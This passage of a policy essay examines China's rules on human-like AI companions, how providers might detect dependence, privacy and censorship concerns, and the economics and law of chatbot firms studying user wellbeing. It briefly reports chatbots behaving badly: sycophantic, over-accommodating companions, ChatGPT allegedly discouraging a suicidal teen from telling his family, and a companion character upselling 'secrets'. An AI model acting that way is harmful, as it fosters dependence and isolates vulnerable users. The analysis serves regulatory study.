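The final text is weaker on dependence. It no longer explicitly requires providers to assess how dependent each user is, and the pop-up duty begins only when a provider "discovers" a tendency towards dependence. A company might argue that it therefore has no duty to check for dependence, although the Measures also require it to be capable of warning about over-dependence, which it can hardly do without looking for the signs.

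The required response is also modest. The pop-up must remind the user that AI generated the conversation, which the student already knew. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind all users to watch their time. California and New York require reminders every three hours.

The draft prohibited providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a "design goal". The final version calls these "service goals", which could make it easier to apply the ban to decisions after launch, such as how often an app sends notifications. Under either wording, a regulator would have to establish the company's goal, and few companies would put a prohibited goal in writing.

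A separate ban in Article 8 looks more useful because a regulator would not have to prove the company's goal. It covers excessively accommodating users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, to the detriment of users' real relationships. This is close to a legal ban on harmful sycophancy. It fits the student's experience well, though the regulator would still need evidence that the chatbot had damaged her friendships.

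### Distress and emergency contacts

If a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must promptly generate replies that calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly shows a risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must help the user and contact their guardian or emergency contact.

The draft would also have required a staff member to take over a conversation in which someone explicitly raised suicide. Singer and Sheehan report that the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final Measures drop the takeover but extend emergency contacts to adults of all ages.

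The case for contacting someone is strong. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family find out about his suicidal thoughts, and a call to them might have changed what happened. But some people confide in a chatbot because they can't confide in their families. China Newsweek's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes a woman, Cheng Lu, who turned to an AI character because people she told about her struggles with family, studies and friendships thought she was being melodramatic. A user like her might give a false contact or stop mentioning her worst thoughts if she knew the company could call a relative.

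The rules became stricter than the draft for minors and looser for older people. The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors applies even if parents consent. Providers must also offer a minors' mode with time limits, and let guardians block characters, restrict spending and see a summary of the child's use. An older widow, for example, may now talk to a chatbot that imitates her late husband, which the draft would have prohibited.

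### The security assessment

A provider must assess its service when it launches a human-like service or adds related functions, when new technology changes the service significantly, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Risks to national security or the public interest also trigger an assessment, and regulators can order one.

The report goes to the provincial internet regulator, which shares the information with other agencies. It must cover:

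- safety measures and the handling of training data
- how the provider identifies and responds to users in extreme situations
- the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service
- protections for minors and older people
- complaints, and the correction of serious safety problems.

This list includes some of the data a wellbeing evaluation would need, especially hours of use. But a company could report that its users average 50 minutes a day without finding out whether they are lonelier than they were six months ago. The draft would have required the assessment to cover compliance with most of the provider's duties, including the duty to assess dependence, but the final list doesn't mention dependence.

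*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes something closer to a wellbeing evaluation, with independent, published audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with rising loneliness and less human contact. The Chinese assessment is neither independent nor public. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a provider's premises. If a provider has not done a proper assessment, regulators must order a new one. App stores must also check that a service has completed the assessment, and can refuse or remove it if it has not.

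### How a provider might detect dependence

The simplest way to detect dependence is to look at when and how long people use the service. Someone who talks to a companion until 4 a.m. every night may well be dependent, but she may simply work nights. A provider could also look for signs in the conversation, such as a user writing that she cancelled plans so she could keep talking to the chatbot. It could also give users a short questionnaire about sleep, friends and attempts to cut down.

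*Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, found that the signs of behavioural addiction people described varied with the role their companion played. A detector designed around romantic companions might therefore miss addiction in a student who treats her chatbot as a tutor and confidant.

Suppose an app has a million users and 2% of them are dependent. A detector that catches 80% of those 20,000 people finds 16,000. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other users, it flags 49,000 people who are not dependent, about three quarters of everyone who sees the pop-up. These mistakes matter little if the only result is a pop-up, although users who see too many pop-ups may start ignoring them.

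A mistaken call to a relative is much worse. In an app with one million users, a detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand each week would produce about 1,000 false alarms a week. If these were spread randomly among users, about 5% of users would have a relative contacted by mistake within a year. Role-play makes such errors more likely, because a user may write a despairing speech for a character. Staff could check each alert before contacting anyone, but a stranger would then read the conversation.

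The Measures set no minimum level of accuracy. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the hardest part of applying them is the lack of measurable thresholds, both for inducing addiction and for distress that calls for human help (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026). Technical standards may eventually provide them, but on the day the Measures took effect, an official at China's electronics standards institute said that supporting standards were still needed (Guo, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026).

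Standards could create loopholes in the rules. While the rules were still in draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write Chinese standards, proposed that a chatbot should count as offering "emotional interaction" if it met any two of three criteria. These were that it actively recognises emotions, that the results affect its replies, and that it has a structured empathetic style. Because the second criterion depends on the first, a chatbot without emotion recognition could meet only the third, however warm it was. A company could therefore escape the rules by switching off emotion recognition, even though that function might help it detect that a user was in danger. The test would work better if it counted a language model's ordinary ability to respond to a user's mood as emotion recognition.

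### How much monitoring the duties require

A company can issue a two-hour reminder by tracking only how long someone has been using the chatbot. It could base a dependence warning mainly on patterns of use and voluntary questionnaires, without analysing what people write. To detect a risk of suicide, however, its software has to examine all users' conversations to find the few people at risk.

Defenders of the rules can reply that the company's model already processes every message to answer it. The company intrudes further if it then labels a user as suicidal or addicted, keeps that label, and connects it to her identity and a relative's phone number. Beijing Daily (2026) found that one app, MoMood, required adults to enter their name, national identity number and an emergency contact's number. A leak of such records could do users serious harm.

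The Measures require providers to protect users' privacy while identifying risks, but don't explain how to reconcile the two. Users can delete their chat history, and providers can't share it with third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise. The Measures don't limit how long a company may keep a record that someone was in distress, or specify which employees may see it. It would be sensible to delete most of these records quickly, though a company would need to keep some, ideally with users' consent, to study whether its interventions helped.

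The Measures also serve censorship. The first item on their list of prohibited content includes incitement to subvert the state, "historical nihilism" (the Communist Party's term for accounts of history it rejects) and anything contrary to "core socialist values", while encouraging suicide comes second. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already imposed political controls on chatbots. The Measures add a duty to monitor users' emotional state and collect their personal contacts, under rules that the police help enforce. A user who is despairing about politics therefore has good reason to wonder who might read what she writes.

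Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable people by a single standard and propose also considering mental condition. A depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a healthy 70-year-old, but providers would have to find out who is depressed, which would make the privacy problem worse.

### What happened to the companions

The largest general chatbots avoided much of this by closing the feature that let users create their own AI characters. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June, and Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on 15 July. Doubao's notice mentioned only a product adjustment, and *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the timing does not prove the Measures caused the closures. Zhang thinks the companies had too many characters to check individually and closed the feature to be safe, which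 is plausible.

The closures themselves distressed some users. China Newsweek interviewed Yang Shuming, whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in late June. She had built a character with his voice and their shared memories. Four days after finishing it, she learned that Doubao was withdrawing the feature, which she said felt like losing him again.

Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote and thousands of comments and replies. Users tried to save their conversations or rebuild their companions elsewhere, but a rebuilt character often seemed like a stranger. One user wrote that people may turn to AI "because other emotional support is unavailable", so removing it leaves them with less. Many users supported safeguards such as identity checks and time reminders if they could keep their companions. Posts like these over-represent people upset enough to write, so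 they can't show how common such distress was or whether other users were better off.

The Measures require providers to announce a closure in advance where possible, but they set no minimum notice and don't require support for users who have become attached to the chatbot. The closure of a companion service is one of the few cases where a company knows exactly when a possible harm would occur, so it could survey willing users beforehand and again some months later.

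Many users moved to specialist companion apps that stayed open, such as Xingye and ByteDance's Maoxiang. Beijing Daily tested several of these apps as the rules took effect and found AI labels in small, pale text that was almost invisible against some characters' pictures. After about ten exchanges, one Xingye character offered to reveal new "secrets" for the equivalent of 4 yuan. The closures may therefore have sent some of the most attached users to businesses that depend more on users' emotional attachment.

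Xingye tightened its minors' mode, which now requires a guardian's details, offers fewer characters and locks children out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. MoMood suspended its service in May and returned with age checks.

### Enforcement so far

No fine under the Measures appears to have been reported. Most known action has concerned sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, especially for children. In May, before the Measures took effect, Hangzhou officials had the companion app EchoMe withdrawn after journalists exposed problems including sexualised characters and a minors' mode that users could skip. A campaign in Shanghai removed 14,000 AI characters, according to a commentator quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily. In July the national regulator began a four-month campaign to protect minors online, which targets AI characters that produce suggestive content. People's Daily Online (2026) reported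 in September that a separate campaign against the misuse of AI had entered its second stage, with harm to minors among its targets.

None of this shows that regulators have tested the dependence rules. Officials can open an app to confirm that a character is sexualised, just as Italian and British regulators could check for missing age barriers. Proving that an app had damaged someone's friendships would take much longer. Regulators may also have raised concerns about dependence in private, because the Measures let them summon a company's managers and demand changes without publishing anything.

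### The five questions

The duty falls on whoever provides the service to the public in China. Dong and Wang think the Measures don't define the regulated parties clearly enough, and they want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This matters when one company runs the app and another supplies the model. The main duties apply to any service that offers sustained emotional interaction, even if it hasn't harmed anyone.

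Providers must report how long people use the service, but they don't have to track users' mental health over time. The duty to warn of over-dependence could still lead a careful company to do some research. To know whether its way of detecting over-dependence works, it would have to compare the results with a better measure, probably by surveying a sample of users. The Measures don't require this check, and a company could simply flag everyone who exceeds a certain number of hours.

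If another Chinese law already sets a penalty for the breach, that law applies. If none does, regulators can warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers someone's life or health and causes actual harm. Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, together earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, which means they earned the maximum fine, roughly $29,000, about every ten hours. Suspension or removal from app stores is a far more serious threat. Fines go to the state, and the Measures do not give users their own claim for compensation.

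The best defence for a general chatbot's provider is that the product offers no sustained emotional interaction. This is easier to argue now that the largest general chatbots have removed their custom characters, but a student in Shanghai could still talk about her worries in Doubao's ordinary chat window. If she did so every night and a regulator noticed, the defence should fail.

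## How the routes change a developer's reasons to study its users

The law rarely forces a chatbot company to follow its users for months, so whether the company does so depends largely on what it expects to gain. In simple terms, a wellbeing evaluation pays for itself if:

penalties avoided + lost sales avoided > cost of the study + cost of what it reveals

Each term is an expected value, an amount of money multiplied by the chance of gaining or losing it.

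- **Penalties avoided** are fines and damages, multiplied by how far the study lowers the chance of paying them. It lowers that chance only if the results are reassuring or the company acts on them.
- **Lost sales avoided** come from customers who would leave after a scandal, or schools that want evidence before they buy.
- **The cost of the study** covers participants, researchers and clinicians.
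- **The cost of what it reveals** includes changing a feature that keeps people paying, and handing plaintiffs a damaging document.

### A small app and a large developer

In this invented example, a small companion app has revenue of $10 million a year and a large developer has $50 billion. Each has a 20% chance of a $10 million penalty, and a study would reduce that chance to 10%. The study follows 3,200 users for a year, each of whom is paid $100, and costs another $480,000 to run. The large developer doesn't need a larger study, because a survey's precision depends mainly on how many people take part, not on how many use the product.

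Suppose the study also protects sales worth 0.5% of annual revenue but has a 25% chance of finding a serious problem. Fixing that problem would cost 4% of annual revenue, because the heaviest users are often the best customers. The expected cost of fixing what the study finds is therefore 1% of annual revenue.

| Term | Small app | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties avoided | $1,000,000 | $1 million |
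| Lost sales avoided | $50,000 | $250 million |
| Cost of the study | $800,000 | $0.8 million |
| Cost of what it reveals | $100,000 | $500 million |
| Net result | Gain of $150,000 | Loss of $249.8 million |

The small app has a financial reason to do the study only because of the penalty, without which it would lose $850,000 on the study. The penalty makes almost no difference to the large developer. If the two percentages of revenue were swapped, the large developer would gain about $249 million from the study even if it could not be fined.

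On the original figures, the large developer would break even only if the penalty were about $2.5 billion, or 5% of its revenue. That equals about 420 verdicts the size of K.G.M.'s. A fine of 6% of turnover, the maximum under the Digital Services Act, would be enough, but regulators rarely fine companies close to the maximum. A maximum set only as a percentage is weak against the small app instead, because 6% of its revenue is only $600,000. Laws that set the maximum at a fixed sum or a percentage, whichever is higher, can influence both companies.

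Small companies can also escape large penalties by being "judgment-proof", the economists' term for having too little money to pay. If the app is worth only $5 million, its owners can't lose more than that, and the study would cost them $350,000 more than it saved. Character Technologies' bankruptcy shows this is a realistic concern for companion apps.

The cost of an order to stop operating rises automatically with a company's revenue. If a country provides 5% of each company's revenue, a one-month suspension there would cost the large developer about $208 million and the small app about $42,000.

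Meta's recent losses show the same difference in scale. K.G.M.'s $6 million award would "barely register" on the defendants' balance sheets (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*). Meta's shares fell half a percent after the $567 million order in New Mexico (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*). The settlement with the other states was much larger, at about three months' profit (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

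Small awards can also add up. The credit rating agency Moody's counted more than 4,000 pending cases over addictive software against 166 companies, according to OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (2026). If each ended in a $6 million award, the total would exceed $24 billion.

The model leaves out some motives. Researchers may care about users, and a company may want to recruit people who do. OpenAI's staff helped with the 2025 trial even though its results could be used against the company. But the table has no line for the hypothetical student's depression, which affects the result only if somebody makes the company pay for it or customers leave because of it.

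### How Meta's research became evidence against it

New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to someone who creates a nuisance "knowingly", and much of the evidence of what Meta knew came from its own staff. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cited testimony about an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that features such as autoplay were "addictive-like". A 2020 presentation, drawing on nearly 80 of Meta's product studies, described teenagers as very vulnerable because their capacity for judgment was still developing. It also contained a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then less time on the app.

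Meta's Project Mercury came closer to a wellbeing evaluation. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta called off further work and did not publish the results, according to court filings described by Carrier Management (2025). School districts suing Meta obtained the documents through discovery and now cite the study as evidence that the company hid what it knew.

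According to Fast Company, Meta's communications director, Andy Stone, replied that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them had felt better when they stopped using it. This objection is reasonable, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT users has a similar weakness. But the objection is a better argument for a more careful study than for ending the research.

CNBC reported that Meta began restricting its research teams after Frances Haugen, a former employee, became a whistleblower in 2021. OpenAI and Anthropic later invested heavily in their own researchers, according to the same report, which Currier quotes on a copyright blog. According to Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, a former Meta researcher told a Senate committee that the company would not let her measure how many children were harmed in virtual reality.

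A company might restrict research to prevent leaks, save money or avoid bad publicity, so these accounts don't establish that fear of lawsuits was the reason. But discovery seems to have affected the 2026 settlement. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson that Meta settled partly because it risked more damaging internal evidence becoming public. She was outside the negotiations, but her explanation is plausible.

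### Whether ignorance protects a company

A company that avoids research can still be liable for what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. The evidence from the Meta trials offers a "roadmap" to proving constructive knowledge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*. Complaints, employees' warnings and published studies can all help prove it. For example, Bernard and Hendrix found that the October 2026 state complaints against OpenAI rely on whistleblowers and other internal critics. To prevent such evidence, a company would have to silence its staff as well as cancel its studies.

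Plaintiffs can also prove harm without the company's research, and a company without good evidence of its own can do little except criticise theirs. In New Mexico, the health scientist Zachary Ward used a 2023 state survey of students and the medical literature to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but Judge Biedscheid found it reasonable.

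Yet a developer may still gain some legal advantage from not studying its users. Jurors may find an internal warning more persuasive than an academic paper. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which can include knowingly disregarding a danger. A company that never studied its users can more easily deny knowing of a danger than one that found harm and carried on.

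Suppose a company that has never studied its users faces one lawsuit, with a 30% chance of paying $3 million. Its expected cost is $900,000. If it had found harm and ignored it, the chance might rise to 60% and punitive damages might double the award to $6 million, for an expected cost of $3.6 million. If it had found harm and promptly fixed the problem, the chance might fall to 10%, for an expected cost of $300,000.

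If the product is harmful, a study lowers the expected cost only when there is at least an 82% chance that managers will act on it. A company's lawyers may not be that confident that managers will act, especially if the harmful feature is also profitable. So the legal danger comes mainly from ignoring research, but it can still deter a company from doing any.

### Compulsory evaluation

A legal duty to evaluate users' wellbeing would prevent a company from choosing not to study it. The duty would also stop a company from gaining an advantage over a more careful competitor by skipping this research.

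But a company could satisfy a vague duty with a study too small to detect a modest effect. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a trial needs roughly 1,570 people in each of two groups. With 100 in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 or more. The law would therefore have to set a minimum size and length, and require companies to include enough heavy users and report how many people dropped out.

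The duty would be a heavy burden for small companies. The study in the example costs 8% of the small app's annual revenue. A regulator could let such companies pay into a shared study, although users of different apps might respond differently.

Companies also need to choose outcomes that matter. In New Mexico, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments when it could have measured value "over the long run". Another expert pointed out that Meta's public safety reports measured how well it detected problems, not how common they were. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* advised social media and generative AI companies that "you should have metrics if you have a safety program". That is good advice, but a company could follow it by counting crisis referrals without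 measuring what happened to the users it referred.

### Outside audits and independent researchers

Meta's settlement offers a model for an audit. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the auditor may examine raw data and internal communications, and report concerns to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding, and the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential.

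After about an hour with the settlement, the law professor Matthew Lawrence criticised it in Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, for containing "no real disclosure of harm", no monitoring of internal data that he could see, and no duty of care. His point about monitoring seems too strong because the auditor has access to raw data, though the auditor will be checking Meta's compliance and not teenagers' wellbeing.

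A company may be more open with an auditor who keeps its worst results confidential. However, the student couldn't use a confidential report to decide whether to keep confiding in ChatGPT, and other researchers couldn't check it. An auditor of a chatbot could publish the methods and main results while keeping trade secrets and users' conversations private.

If independent researchers had access to data and were likely to find a problem anyway, a company would gain less by avoiding its own study and have more reason to find the problem first. Published results would also make it harder for other companies to say they could not have known.

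Chat logs alone would not be enough, so the researchers would also have to ask volunteers to answer questionnaires over several months.

### Legal protection for good-faith studies

American evidence law gives some protection to companies that fix their products. In federal courts, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or the company negligent. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. Federal courts have generally not extended their rule to the investigation that led to the improvement, so a company's study may be admitted as evidence even if the resulting repair is excluded.

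Medicine and aviation go further in protecting those who report mistakes. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved safety organisations without making those analyses available to plaintiffs, although the patient's original records remain available. Pilots can report many unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA and avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Both systems are based on the assumption that people will report more problems when reporting is less risky for them.

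None of the chatbot laws described earlier gives companies similar protection for wellbeing research. Broad protection would be risky. It could have hidden much of the research used against Meta, and companies might label any embarrassing memo as a safety study.

A narrower rule could let plaintiffs use a study to prove that the product was harmful, but not to obtain punitive damages. In the earlier example, this would halve the expected cost of ignoring a bad result, from $3.6 million to $1.8 million. The company would then benefit from doing a study if managers were at least 60% likely to act on it, instead of 82%. The drawback is that ignoring a bad result would also become cheaper.

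Legislators could reduce that drawback by making the protection temporary and conditional. A company might have to register its methods in advance, publish the results, and address any serious danger within six months. If it did nothing, plaintiffs could use the study in full. The student's lawyers would still have her chat logs and a published study of people like her, which is more than they would have without the research.

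### What insurers might require

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability by letting a company pay a premium instead of the damages. Insurers could restore some of that effect by charging less to companies that study their users, but at present they seem more interested in excluding AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers used to cover many AI risks implicitly but are now defining what they cover, more often by excluding AI risks than by explicitly promising to pay for them.

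Insurance Journal (2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI from ISO, an organisation that writes standard insurance forms. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from general business liability policies. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage from product liability insurance. Chatbots meet the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained model that can create text, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

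The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes. It applies to the use or development of AI and to breaches of legal duties concerning AI.

An exclusion would affect claims for psychological harm unevenly. A suicide is a bodily injury, so the exclusion could remove coverage that a bereaved family might otherwise have relied on. In many states, depression without physical injury does not count as bodily injury under a general liability policy, so the student's claim might not have been covered even without the exclusion.

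An exclusion makes the company bear the whole loss, which should increase its interest in preventing harm. But if a small company has no insurance and few assets, claimants may receive nothing, and its owners may again ignore any loss larger than the company's value. Insurance that required a wellbeing evaluation would be better for both users and claimants. In the earlier example, an $800,000 study would pay for itself only if it reduced the small app's premiums and other losses by at least that much, so an insurer might have to spread the cost among several customers.

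Insurers will find this risk difficult to price because most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, and nobody yet knows how often chatbot companies will have to pay claims over mental illness. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects many insurers to adopt exclusions quickly but thinks some will cover the risk for a higher premium. Large developers can pay many claims themselves, so insurers would probably have less influence over them.

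### What companies changed, and when

Character Technologies and OpenAI have both made substantial changes since Garcia sued in October 2024. The table places the main ones beside legal events.

| Date | Legal event | Company change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI announces safety measures, including a pop-up that refers users to a suicide helpline |
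| August 4, 2025 | | OpenAI announces break reminders |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI says parental controls are coming |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies | OpenAI introduces parental controls on September 29 |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243; senators introduce the GUARD Act | Character.AI says on October 29 that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 |
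| November 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs sue OpenAI | Character.AI's restriction takes effect |
| January 2026 | Garcia agrees to settle; Kentucky sues Character Technologies | OpenAI announces that it will withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 2026 | Meta loses in New Mexico, then settles with other states | OpenAI introduces its teen version of ChatGPT |
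| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

Several of these changes concern how the products handle crises. Character.AI's pop-up responds to talk of self-harm, and OpenAI's parental controls can alert a parent if the company detects signs of acute distress. Levy reported that OpenAI says its teen version has safeguards to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content.

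Other changes could reduce dependence more directly. Character.AI barred teenagers from the open-ended conversations that Garcia blamed for her son's death. OpenAI let parents set quiet hours and withdrew GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for sycophancy. But none of these changes required either company to find out whether users were less lonely or dependent six months later.

OpenAI has taken smaller steps towards such research. In October 2025 it created an expert council on wellbeing, and in December it offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. The council can advise OpenAI on what to measure, and the grants could pay for long-term studies, but neither commits the company to following its own users over time.

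The lawsuits did not necessarily cause these changes, even when an announcement came on the same day as a complaint. OpenAI announced break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued in August. It had also tried to retire GPT-4o earlier that month, but restored it for paying customers after users protested. When it withdrew the model, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits may have made GPT-4o more expensive to keep, but OpenAI already wanted to replace it.

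The timing of Character.AI's restriction on minors doesn't by itself show whether legal pressure caused it, or which kind of legal pressure did. By late October 2025 the company faced private lawsuits, questions from the Federal Trade Commission, a new California law and a proposed federal ban. Bad publicity and pressure from parents could also have mattered.

The link is clearer when a company agrees to a change in a settlement. For example, a settlement requires Meta to limit teenagers' time on Instagram. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers "during the course of this litigation". He did not say the lawsuit had caused the improvements, but he barred Meta from weakening its minimum protections without the state's agreement or a court order.

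For the chatbot companies, internal records would be much better evidence than dates. If the California cases reach discovery, OpenAI's planning documents could show when its staff began work on parental controls and whether the Raines' lawsuit made them finish sooner. Comparing the companies with similar ones that nobody had sued would also help, provided those weren't changing their products because they expected lawsuits too.
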